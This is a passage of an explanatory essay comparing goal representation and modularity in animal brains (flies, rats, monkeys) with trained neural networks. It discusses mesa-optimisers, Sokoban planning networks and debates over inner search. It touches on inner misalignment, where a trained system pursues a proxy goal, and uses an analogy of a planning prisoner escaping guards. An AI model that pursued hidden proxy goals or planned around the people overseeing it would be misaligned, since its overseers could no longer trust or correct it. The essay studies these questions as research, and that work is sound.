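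Anderson and Finlay (2014) reject this addition in *Allocating structure to function*. They argue that natural selection has to preserve useful behaviours, but that the same neurons can take part in several of them. Their clearest examples come from the worm *C. elegans*, which has so few neurons that researchers can identify each one. A single smell-sensitive neuron can direct the worm towards or away from an odour, depending on the chemical signals around the neuron. A well-fed worm relies almost entirely on one type of neuron to avoid the repellent octanol, but after an hour without food it uses three types.

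They also point out that a genetic change affecting one brain region usually affects others too. If a mutation adds neurons to one part of a developing brain, the parts connected to it adjust, because growing neurons compete for connections and many of those that fail die. General rules of growth can therefore fit new tissue into the brain without separate instructions for each function.

Comparisons between species support part of this argument. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the sizes of brain parts in 182 mammal species. When a core group of parts is ten times larger, the neocortex (most of the human cortex) is on average about 25 times larger, while the system for smell is less than five times larger. The sizes of the neocortex and the core have a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.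 A species with a larger brain will therefore have a much larger neocortex, even if selection never favoured any particular ability.

However, brain sizes vary so widely that a correlation of 0.99 leaves room for substantial differences. The nine-banded armadillo, which finds food by smell, has a neocortex 2.8 times smaller than expected from the size of its core, a smell system 1.5 times larger and a hippocampus twice as large. Species with an unusually large smell system generally have an unusually small neocortex, so evolution can shift the balance between these two systems. These sizes don't show whether evolution can separately shape a face area or a language region within the neocortex, since selection could also alter a region's connections without changing its volume.

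### Which regions fit the premise

The premise that brain regions have distinct functions holds best for the early stages of vision, hearing and touch, for areas that control movement, and for a few regions that respond to complex things such as faces, places and language. Evidence from imaging, stimulation and brain damage supports a distinct face area, though researchers still disagree about what it computes. The evidence for a distinct language network is similarly good, but the network is a group of regions that work together, so it resembles the immune system more than a single organ like the heart.

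The premise that brain regions have separate functions does not hold for the multiple demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task, or for the medial prefrontal neurons that combine reward with choice. It is also doubtful for decisions in mice, at least until experiments show which of the many regions with choice signals the animals need for deciding. Neither a specialised region nor a widespread signal is enough to show whether particular circuits represent goals.

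Only some specialised regions can support the next step of the argument, that selection explains why a part has its function. Early vision is a good candidate, since animals have needed to see for hundreds of millions of years. The face area may be another, if its preference for faces is at least partly inherited. The word region is just as distinct and easy to understand, but its function comes from learning to read.

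## Where brains represent goals and compare actions

A brain can keep pieces of information distinct without storing them in different places, so to find a represented goal, researchers must learn what particular neurons do and whether changing their activity redirects behaviour. They have come closest to this in the fruit fly, whose brain is small enough for them to trace the path from the neurons that represent a goal to those that make the fly turn.

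### A goal direction in the fruit fly

A hot, hungry fruit fly often picks a direction and walks that way for hundreds of body lengths. It does the same when researchers tether it on top of a floating ball, in a virtual world that contains only a bright vertical bar. When the fly turns, the bar moves around it the way the sun would.

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded from two groups of neurons in the fly's central complex, a set of structures in the middle of the insect brain. Each group has one patch of high activity, called a bump, which moves from cell to cell. The bump's position follows the direction the fly is facing in the EPG cells and the direction the fly keeps returning to in the FC2 cells.

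These two directions are the same while a fly walks straight. To separate them, the researchers made the bar jump by 90° and held it there for two seconds, which to the fly is like being turned. The EPG bump moved by about 90°, but on average the FC2 bump stayed where it was. The researchers analysed only trials in which the fly then turned back to its old heading, because they could not assume in the other trials that its goal had stayed the same.

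The FC2 cells might still have reflected a decision made elsewhere, so the researchers moved the bump themselves. They gave the cells a light-sensitive channel and used a laser to activate them at one of two places, about half the width of the structure apart. If the position of the bump sets the goal, switching between the two places should change the fly's heading by nearly 180°. In 16 flies, the headings differed by 166° on average. Ten flies without the channel did not switch headings in this way.

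Each fly settled on a consistent direction for each place the laser stimulated, and took longer to reach that direction when it started out facing further from it. When the researchers instead activated steering cells on one side of the brain, the flies turned towards that side. This kind of turning command has the same effect whichever way the fly is facing, whereas reaching a goal direction requires a left turn from some headings and a right turn from others. The FC2 signal therefore meets the definition of a represented goal.

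### How the fly turns towards its goal

A third group, the PFL3 cells, receives both the heading and the goal. Half of these cells promote left turns and half promote right turns. Mussells Pires and colleagues could predict a cell's firing rate well with this formula:

Firing rate = f(cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀))

H is the fly's heading and G is its goal. H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal the cell responds to most. *d* sets the relative strength of the two inputs, and *f* is a curve that rises more steeply as the total input grows.

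The left and right cells receive the heading signal shifted in opposite directions. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, put the shift at 67.5° each way. A simplified version, in which *f* squares its input and *d* is 1, shows what the shift achieves. If E is the angle by which the fly is facing to the right of its goal, adding up all the cells on each side gives totals proportional to:

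Right cells = 1 + cos(E + 67.5°)

Left cells = 1 + cos(E − 67.5°)

| Where the fly is facing | Right cells | Left cells | Right minus left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | No turn |
| 30° to the left of it | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 | Turn right |
| 90° to the right of it | 0.08 | 1.92 | −1.85 | Turn left |
| Directly away from it | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | No turn |

The comparison depends on the curve *f*. If the cells only added their two inputs, the positive and negative parts would cancel across the group, and both totals would be zero whatever the fly's heading.

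According to the last row of the table, a fly facing directly away from its goal would receive no signal to turn, but real flies turn fast in this position. Westeinde and colleagues found that a related group, the PFL2 cells, is most active then. When the researchers activated these cells artificially, the flies turned in an unpredictable direction and stopped walking forward. Any turn breaks the balance between the left and right cells, which can then steer the fly toward its goal. This arrangement also lets the fly correct large errors quickly and small ones gently, which keeps it from overshooting.

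Anatomists had partly anticipated this. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a 2021 study, suggested that PFL3 cells might direct turns towards a goal. It based this on a shift in their wiring, which could be found only by mapping individual connections.

### What a fly can remember

In another experiment, Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from one direction for 30 seconds, and the flies turned to face it. They then turned off the air and rotated the virtual world by 180°. The flies usually turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and some could do this for all six directions tested. Flies with blocked EPG cells still faced the wind while it blew, but did not return to its direction afterwards. A fly can face a blowing wind using only a rule such as "if the air comes from the left, turn left", but it needs a memory and a sense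 of heading to return to that direction later.

Flies' responses to visual cues show a similar contrast. According to *Innate visual attraction before, during and after escape from adverse substrates*, flies with a disrupted heading system can still walk towards a stripe but cannot keep to an arbitrary direction relative to one. The same animal can therefore reach one destination by reflex and another by using a represented goal.

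The FC2 goal also changes with experience. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, let flies walk along the edge of a virtual plume of vinegar odour. The flies repeatedly left the plume and came back, although nothing in the clean air outside indicated where it was. In the six flies the researchers recorded, the FC2 bump began to point towards the plume several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing the FC2 cells made flies less successful at returning. When the researchers removed a plume, flies kept heading in the direction that had led back to it, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres.

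The bump may be only a temporary copy of the goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw it drift while the fly's longer-term direction seemed unchanged, and they suggest that the memory might be stored in the strengths of connections between neurons. Some goals last a long time. The preprint *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (Weisman, Mohren and colleagues, 2025) describes a tethered fly that ended up 264 metres from its virtual starting point after more than a week. Flies could also return to their chosen direction after twelve hours in darkness.

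This circuit computes one turn from one heading and one goal. It doesn't generate several routes and pick the best, so it belongs with the thermostat as a system that represents a goal but doesn't search. The goal is only one influence on the fly's movements. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* identifies a neuron that combines the PFL3 signal with steering signals from smell and temperature on their way to the legs.

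### The devaluation test

Psychologists can test whether a rat has a goal by observing its behaviour, though nobody can yet trace a goal through its brain cell by cell. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because training has made the lever trigger the press directly, without any expectation of food. Psychologists can distinguish the two by making the food less valuable to the rat and seeing whether it presses less.

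In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones. Illness could not explain the difference, since both groups had been ill.

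Many researchers now use fullness instead of illness. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, a 2013 study, gives a typical procedure:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for one kind of pellet.
2. On the test day it can eat as much as it likes for an hour. It gets either the pellets it worked for or another kind it knows.
3. The lever returns, but for the first five minutes pressing it produces nothing.
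4. The researchers repeat the test with the other kind of pellet and compare the number of presses.

The third step is important because the lever delivers no pellets. If it did, the rat could learn from them that pressing now brings something unappealing. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining two things it already knows: that the lever produces these pellets and that it no longer wants them. In a version with two levers, the rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016) pressed less on the lever for the devalued food than on the other one. A general loss of appetite would have reduced pressing on both levers.

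Adams found in 1982 that rats whose presses had earned 100 pellets were sensitive to devaluation, but after more practice, when their presses had earned 500, rats were not. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*. Similarly, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports that briefly trained mice pressed less when they had just drunk their fill of the flavour they had been earning.

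The evidence for goals is stronger than the evidence for habits, because researchers usually infer a habit from the absence of an effect. In *Lesion of striatal patches disrupts habitual behaviors and increases behavioral variability* (2020), for example, 12 undamaged mice pressed a lever for sugar at rates that did not differ significantly whether they had eaten sugar or ordinary chow beforehand. This fits a habit, but an experiment this small could also miss a modest change.

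### Brain damage that removes one kind of control

Either kind of control can be lost without the other, depending on which brain region is damaged. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau compared rats with damage to two neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic and infralimbic areas. The table shows whether the rats pressed less after devaluation.

| Damage | After little training | After long training |
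|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Prelimbic cortex | No | No |
| Infralimbic cortex | Yes | Yes |

Rats with prelimbic damage behaved out of habit from the start, and rats with infralimbic damage never formed the habit. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton, Bernard Balleine and colleagues found a similar pattern in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. In 2004 they reported that rats with damage to its outer part stayed sensitive to devaluation after training that normally produces a habit. In 2005 they reported that damage to its inner part made rats insensitive to devaluation after training that normally leaves them goal-directed.

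Later experiments have separated the two kinds of control in other ways. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* (2021), researchers caused inflammation in a region that supplies the striatum with dopamine. The rats had trouble forming habits but could still learn new goal-directed actions. Interrupting communication between regions can have a narrower effect. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* (2019) describes rats with damage that interrupted links between the thalamus and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. They still preferred the lever for the food they had not just eaten. Rats with one of these links interrupted had difficulty only after the researchers swapped which lever produced which food.

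These are double dissociations, which have the same limits here as elsewhere in the brain. They show which regions an ability depends on, but they don't identify a single place where the goal is stored, because several regions contribute to each kind of control. They do show that two mechanisms can produce the same lever press, and that only one of them depends on what the animal currently wants.

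Differences within the striatum are evidence against inferring goals from anatomy. The outer striatum is as distinct as the inner striatum, and its role is about as easy to understand, but the behaviour it supports does not depend on the value of the outcome.

### Hippocampal activity that runs ahead of a rat

A rat could pass the devaluation test without searching, just by looking up what each lever produces. Better evidence of search comes from the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory and navigation. It contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers can decode the rat's location by recording many of these cells at once, and sometimes the decoded location moves ahead of the rat's actual position.

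In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded neural activity in rats choosing between two arms of a maze. When a rat paused at the junction, the location decoded from this activity swept forward, first down one arm and then down the other. The sweeps went ahead of the rat more than behind it, so they were unlikely to be just memories of the path it had taken. Kenneth Kay, Loren Frank and colleagues reported in 2020 that as rats approached a fork, the activity could alternate between representing the two options about eight times a second.

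In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded up to 250 neurons at a time in rats moving around an open arena, where they could take almost any path. The arena was two metres square and had 36 food wells. Each day one well served as "home", and the rats alternated between finding food in a random well and returning home. Before a rat set off for home, brief bursts of activity often traced a path from its current position to the home well. The decoded paths matched where the rat went next better than where it had just been, even when it had not made that journey before.

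A search also requires a way to evaluate the options. In 2009 Matthijs van der Meer and Redish found that some neurons in the ventral striatum that respond when a rat receives a reward also fired when it paused at a choice point in a maze. This is consistent with the rat's brain evaluating the arms it imagined, but the experiment did not show that each imagined arm received a score or that the better score determined the choice.

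Other results make it doubtful that bursts of hippocampal activity are plans. Alyssa Carey, Youki Tanaka and van der Meer put food in one arm of a maze and water in the other, and made rats either hungry or thirsty. The rats preferred the arm that had what they lacked, but the bursts more often represented the other arm. In 2021, Anna Gillespie, Frank and colleagues used a maze with eight arms and found that the bursts tended to represent places where the rat had found food before, or had not been for a while, and did not predict where it would go next. These findings suggest that the bursts maintain memories. The findings bear less directly on the sweeps that Johnson and Redish saw, which occur in a different state of hippocampal activity.

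Interfering with the hippocampus has given mixed answers too:

- In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav, Frank and colleagues interrupted the bursts while rats learned to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped track. The rats made more errors in choosing the next outer arm, but not in returning to the middle. They needed the bursts for the choice that depended on memory, but the bursts could have been storing the last trip instead of comparing the next ones.
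- In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody gave rats a choice between two ports. Each usually led to its own reward port, but one time in five it led to the other. Suppose a rat chooses left and, by an unusual transition, finds a reward at the port that normally follows right. Repeating the successful choice would mean going left again, whereas planning would mean going right. Temporarily inactivating the hippocampus made rats plan less.
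- Laura Corbit and Balleine found in 2000 that rats with hippocampal damage could still pass the devaluation test. Laura Bradfield and colleagues have since found that rats do need the hippocampus for it early in training.

Rats therefore seem to represent several possible paths, and planning depends partly on the brain structure that represents them. The evidence that rats search among these paths is good but incomplete, because nobody has yet changed the content of one sweep and shown that the rat's choice changes to match. That experiment would be the counterpart of moving the bump in a fly's brain.

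### Learned predictions and inherited drives

A rat can learn which lever gives food, but something else must make it want food. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, explains this by dividing the brain into two parts. A *learning subsystem*, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and makes plans. A *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly inherited circuits and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) gives the example of a person who tastes a new food and finds it delicious. The taste gives the person a new goal, and they may make elaborate plans to get the food again.

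A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows how an inherited drive can act on something learned. They taught rats that when one lever appeared, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would squirt into their mouths, and that when another appeared, they would get sugar. The rats turned away from the salt lever and approached the sugar lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that depleted their bodies' sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, with no salt following it, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever.

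A rat that had learned only "this lever is bad" would have continued to avoid it until it tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. The result makes sense if the rat stored what the lever predicted and valued that prediction according to its present need:

Value of the lever = predicted saltiness × current value of salt

If the prediction is 1 and the value of salt is −1, the rat avoids the lever. Sodium loss changes the value of salt to +1, and the rat approaches the lever without learning anything new about it. According to Byrnes, the learning subsystem produces the prediction and the steering subsystem supplies the value.

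Researchers can also change such drives directly. In 2017 Brooke Jarvie and Richard Palmiter activated a small group of brainstem neurons that respond to sodium deficiency, and mice with plenty of sodium consumed more salt. Yexica Aponte, Scott Sternson and colleagues had already made well-fed mice eat voraciously in 2011 by activating certain neurons in the hypothalamus.

These drives connect goals to evolution more directly than the fly's compass does. Evolution gave the fly a way to hold a direction, but the fly's experience determines which direction. Robinson and Berridge's rats had never been short of salt, so they could not have learned from experience to seek salt when short of it.

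An essay in the magazine Asterisk defends Byrnes's division. It cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one might expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. But these regions also control breathing, hormones and many other bodily functions, so they might need many cell types anyway. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) provides more specific evidence from flies. It traces a path from pain sensors in a fly's legs to dopamine neurons in a learning centre. With this inherited wiring, the fly should be able to learn which smells mean safety. This is a prediction, though, and the wiring alone does not show that flies learn this way.

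One difficulty is that people feel rewarded or ashamed because of things no inherited circuit could recognise, such as a colleague's opinion. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, an assessor that predicts a threat response could link a learned idea, such as losing a job, to an old reaction to danger. Asterisk accepts that the theory's details are far from validated and that testing it would require much better maps of the brain.

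The boundary between the two subsystems may also be less clear than the theory suggests. Young songbirds learn by comparing their own song with a memory of an adult's, and their dopamine neurons signal how close each note is, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. The essay attributes the comparison to an assessor, but this makes it harder to say which part teaches and which learns. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, note that many social behaviours in mammals have both innate and learned components.

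Midler and Vazquez also simulated a way for evolution to influence learning without installing any particular goal. They selected artificial neural networks by their performance after a little training, but passed on only the untrained connections. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before full training, but they needed only 148 rounds of training instead of 1,597. The journal eLife assessed the evidence as incomplete. If real brains evolved in a similar way, some of what they inherit would be a readiness to learn, which belongs to neither of Byrnes's subsystems alone.

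The salt experiment doesn't require Byrnes's division either. In 2014, Peter Dayan and Berridge explained it as learning that uses a model of what each cue predicts, without assigning everything inherited to one subsystem. Both explanations need a learned prediction and a value that can change, which are the parts that matter for whether the rat represents a goal.

### Proxy goals in place of fitness

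The goals in these experiments are all proxies for reproduction. The fly represents a direction, and the rats pursue food or salt. In a 2007 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", a distinction he took from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. For example, a person eats sugar because it tastes sweet. That taste evolved because sweet foods used to help people survive, but the person does not need to know or care about this.

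Experiments can separate a proxy from the benefit that made it useful. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed in 1950 that hungry rats would learn to get a saccharin solution, which is sweet but contains no calories. The following year Sheffield and colleagues found that male rats would learn to run to a female, and keep doing so, even when the researchers prevented any chance of offspring by always separating the pair before ejaculation.

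According to the Asterisk essay, rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything. A taste or a touch gives feedback within seconds. Fitness also depends on relatives and future generations that the animal may never encounter, and until recently no animal had a concept of it. Some people now understand inclusive fitness and could in principle adopt it as a goal, but they would be using a learned concept.

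Some alignment researchers find the salt experiment encouraging because it suggests that a fairly simple inherited mechanism can direct a powerful learner towards a chosen goal. A critic objected that selection for fitness produced complicated machinery that contains no trace of fitness. On this view, the goal only seems simple because people also like salt when they need it, so they imagine that evolution wrote a short instruction to keep salt in balance. Byrnes replies that the relevant comparison is between the genome and a programmer who deliberately writes the steering part of an AI. That may make the experiment useful to engineers, but it doesn't answer the objection about evolution, because selecting organisms by one criterion still produced goals that differ from it.

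### Whether humans count as optimisers

Humans are the most likely explicit optimisers that evolution has produced, and Hubinger and colleagues use them as their example. But the AI researcher Matthew Barnett has doubted that humans fit their definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. He argued that presumably no part of the brain encodes an objective function that a person then tries to maximise. Most of what people do also comes from habit, imitation and quick judgement. On this view, describing a person as maximising something may be a useful approximation, but it will often predict their behaviour badly.

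One reply is that people sometimes optimise explicitly, for example when they plan how to get out of debt. An imaginary prison shows why this might be enough. One prisoner thinks only about escape, another plans an escape for an hour a day, and a third would leave only if someone left the door open. The second prisoner lives mostly like the third, but the guards should worry about the second almost as much as the first, because both of them could find a way past several layers of security at once. Byrnes accordingly counts humans as optimisers as long as they "at least sometimes use foresight / planning to pursue goals".

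Psychological evidence supports this reply. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud, and they described several candidate moves, imagined the responses and compared the resulting positions. A player's goal can also change while their knowledge stays the same, as the definition requires. Someone who agrees to lose to a child, for example, can use the same understanding of chess to look for bad moves.

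There is also some evidence for brain signals that could score the options. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006 that when monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to how much the monkey valued an option, whichever juice it was. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues showed that stimulating this area could change monkeys' choices. These neurons put different options on a common scale, but their responses adjust to the range of options available. They look more like a way of scoring the options present than a permanent record of what the monkey wants.

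Barnett is therefore probably right that no part of the brain contains one objective for everything a person does. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not have to apply to a whole life, and it fits a person comparing plans for a particular end. A defender of Barnett's position could still say that the difference matters in practice. Someone looking for a single stored objective in the second prisoner's brain might find many temporary ones instead, and miss the plan to escape because the prisoner happened to be reading at the time.

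## Modules and goals in trained neural networks

Researchers can edit what an artificial neural network represents and see whether its output changes, because a computer holds the activity of every unit and the strength, or *weight*, of every connection. Nobody can yet do the equivalent in a rat by rewriting one of the paths that its hippocampus represents and seeing whether it changes its choice. Most networks learn by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. A trained network is therefore an optimised system, and researchers can test separately whether it has modules, whether those modules specialise, and whether anything inside it represents a goal.

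### Modules that do not specialise

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built modularity into small networks to test whether the modules would specialise. Each network had two modules of 25 neurons, each densely connected internally. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to identify one module's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other module's digit otherwise. This task suits a division of labour because each module can identify its own digit and needs only one piece of information from the other module, whether the other digit is odd or even.

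Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. For this design, the modularity score is:

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is highest, at 0.5, when nothing connects the modules. If *p* is 0.1, Q is about 0.41, or four-fifths of the maximum. But the modules still have about 62 connections in each direction, enough to exchange far more than the one fact they need.

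The researchers measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing*: they froze the trained network and trained a small extra network to read each digit from one module's activity. A specialised module should reveal its own digit much better than the other one.
- *Ablation*: they trained a readout that used both modules, then silenced one module to see which digit became harder to identify.
- *Correlation*: they kept one digit the same and changed the other. A specialised module's activity should stay similar when only the other module's digit changes.

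All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply as Q approached its maximum. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) describes earlier experiments with modules of 100 neurons, in which two of three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49.

How much the modules specialised also depended on the task and the network's resources. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because identifying one digit helped identify the other. They specialised more when neurons and connections were scarce. For example, if both modules received both digits, specialisation appeared mainly when a module was too small to identify both. Giving each module its own output reduced specialisation, because one module often determined the decision and learned to recognise both digits. Specialisation could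 also change while the network processed a single pair of images, dropping as soon as well-connected modules began to exchange signals.

These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of modularity. But the task was almost ideal for specialisation, so it is informative that the networks did not specialise at high values of Q. This result matters most for brains, where a map of connections might show clear modules whose functions are thoroughly mixed.

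### Specialised units in language models

Language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, provide evidence about specialisation in much larger networks. Neuroscientists find the language network in a person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to nonsense words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same comparison to look for language-selective units in 18 models. Silencing the most selective units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, but silencing randomly chosen units did not. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning and social understanding.

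This shows that the units contribute to language, but not that they represent a goal. Damaging a specialised part should make a system worse at something, whereas changing a represented goal should leave the system competent but direct it towards a different outcome, as happened when researchers moved the bump of activity in a fly's brain.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found more extensive specialisation in six larger models. They used 46 tasks involving language or formal, physical or social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the answers and selected the top 0.1 per cent for each task. The selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent between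 tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent between tasks of different kinds.

The researchers then disrupted the neurons selected for one task by giving them the activity they would have had for the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on a different task.

| Neurons disrupted | Average loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Average loss on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
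| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues call this organisation modular, but they measured specialisation. The experiments do not show whether the neurons for social reasoning, for example, have more connections with one another than with the rest of the model. The four sets of neurons are mostly in the same layers, so they are not separate as organs are. The experiments also did not test whether the model has goals of its own. Some of the social tasks included questions about the goals of characters in a story, but a model can represent what a character wants without using that to choose its own actions.

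The way researchers select neurons can affect how modular a network appears. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports tests of neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models. Disrupting the Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but disrupting the English-selective neurons did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. How separate the languages looked depended on whether the researchers ranked neurons by how strongly they responded or by how much changing them would affect the model's errors. A neuron can respond strongly to a language without contributing much to how the model processes it.

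### A network that learned to plan

The clearest evidence of planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error. It had no built-in component for predicting the effects of moves or comparing plans. Each of its three layers stored 32 numbers for every square of the board and updated them three times before each move.

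Bush and colleagues suspected that a network that planned would track, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to predict these directions from the numbers the network stored for that square. The probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, so the network was representing its future moves.

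The decoded moves formed routes across the whole board, connecting boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a longer route sometimes replaced an obvious one that was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans improved as the network kept updating.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers changed them. They designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally took. They added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of a similar size, whose effects varied widely.

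| Layer changed | Player took the long route | With random patterns | Box took the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan was therefore not confined to one layer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) located it more precisely in another network of the same design. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. Of the 96 channels, 59 represented future movements of the player or boxes. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Many of the 59 channels each represented movement in only one direction,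 but the 59 together made up more than half of the network's memory. Neither study found a separate planning module.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds a plan:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player by starting short path segments next to them.
2. Other weights extend the segments by a few squares at each update, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
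3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a segment and erase it, which lets another route emerge.
4. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Researchers tested the second step by making the relevant weights 1.4 times stronger, which allowed a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board. They tested the last step by removing the weights through which two directions suppressed each other, and both routes then stayed active. The network carries out a search, because it generates several routes and keeps those that score better.

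### Whether the planner represents a goal

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the Sokoban network is a *mesa-optimiser*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimiser that arises inside a trained system. But the evidence that the network represents a goal is weaker than the evidence that it searches. The interventions changed the moves it planned, but not its aim of getting boxes onto targets. Some channels mark where the targets are, but they copy information already visible on the board. The tendency to connect boxes with targets seems to come from the many weights that start and extend paths.

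In this respect the targets resemble the antigen in a germinal centre. Moving a target redirects the search, but making the network push boxes *away* from targets would probably require changing weights throughout it. If we call the marked targets a represented goal, the network is an explicit optimiser. We could also say that it searches without storing any instruction about what to do with targets.

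The network's preference for short routes is a clearer case of an aim that is not stored anywhere. In this respect it is like the stable temperature of 37 °C in the toy model of the body. Training penalized long routes by deducting 0.1 points of reward for each step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels did not represent a route's length at all. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. If each end grew by one square per update, a route of six squares would be complete after three updates and a route of ten squares after five. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

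A network that solves mazes provides better evidence of a represented goal. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. They identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly control where the mouse went by changing them. They described the network's representations of its goal as redundant and distributed, so this goal was not in its own module either.

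Small networks that play games may not be typical. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and in a network of a different design, but left open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a general environment. Taufeeque and colleagues also considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise a goal.

### Does training favour search?

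Hubinger and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect trained networks to search. A complicated task may require a huge number of responses, and a procedure that searches for a good response can be much shorter than a list of them. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour search.

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov objects to this in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. He thinks that people overrate short programs because human programmers find them easy to write. The shortest program for sorting a pack of cards may be one that shuffles it until it happens to be in order, but this takes far too long. A network usually has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory for each response. If it had 50 steps and needed ten to evaluate a plan, it could evaluate only five plans one after another. Searching would use steps that a better set of learned rules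 could use, so gradient descent may select the rules instead.

Vendrov's argument is about search and does not rule out represented goals, since a network could have a goal without searching, as a thermostat does. He expects search to develop in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. Sokoban is similar, because every level has a new layout and mistakes can be permanent. The planning networks therefore do not refute his broader claim, which allowed for such exceptions.

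Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- A network might learn many rules of thumb and use them to make a small search much more efficient. Vendrov agrees that search is a matter of degree and that networks may already do this, but he would not call a system very search-like if its rules did most of the work.
- The alignment researcher John Wentworth defines search as a general method that can take many different problems and return a good solution to each. On this definition, a person who solves a problem by breaking it into parts or finding an analogy is searching, even if they consider few complete solutions. Vendrov replies that people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and so do little search in his sense.
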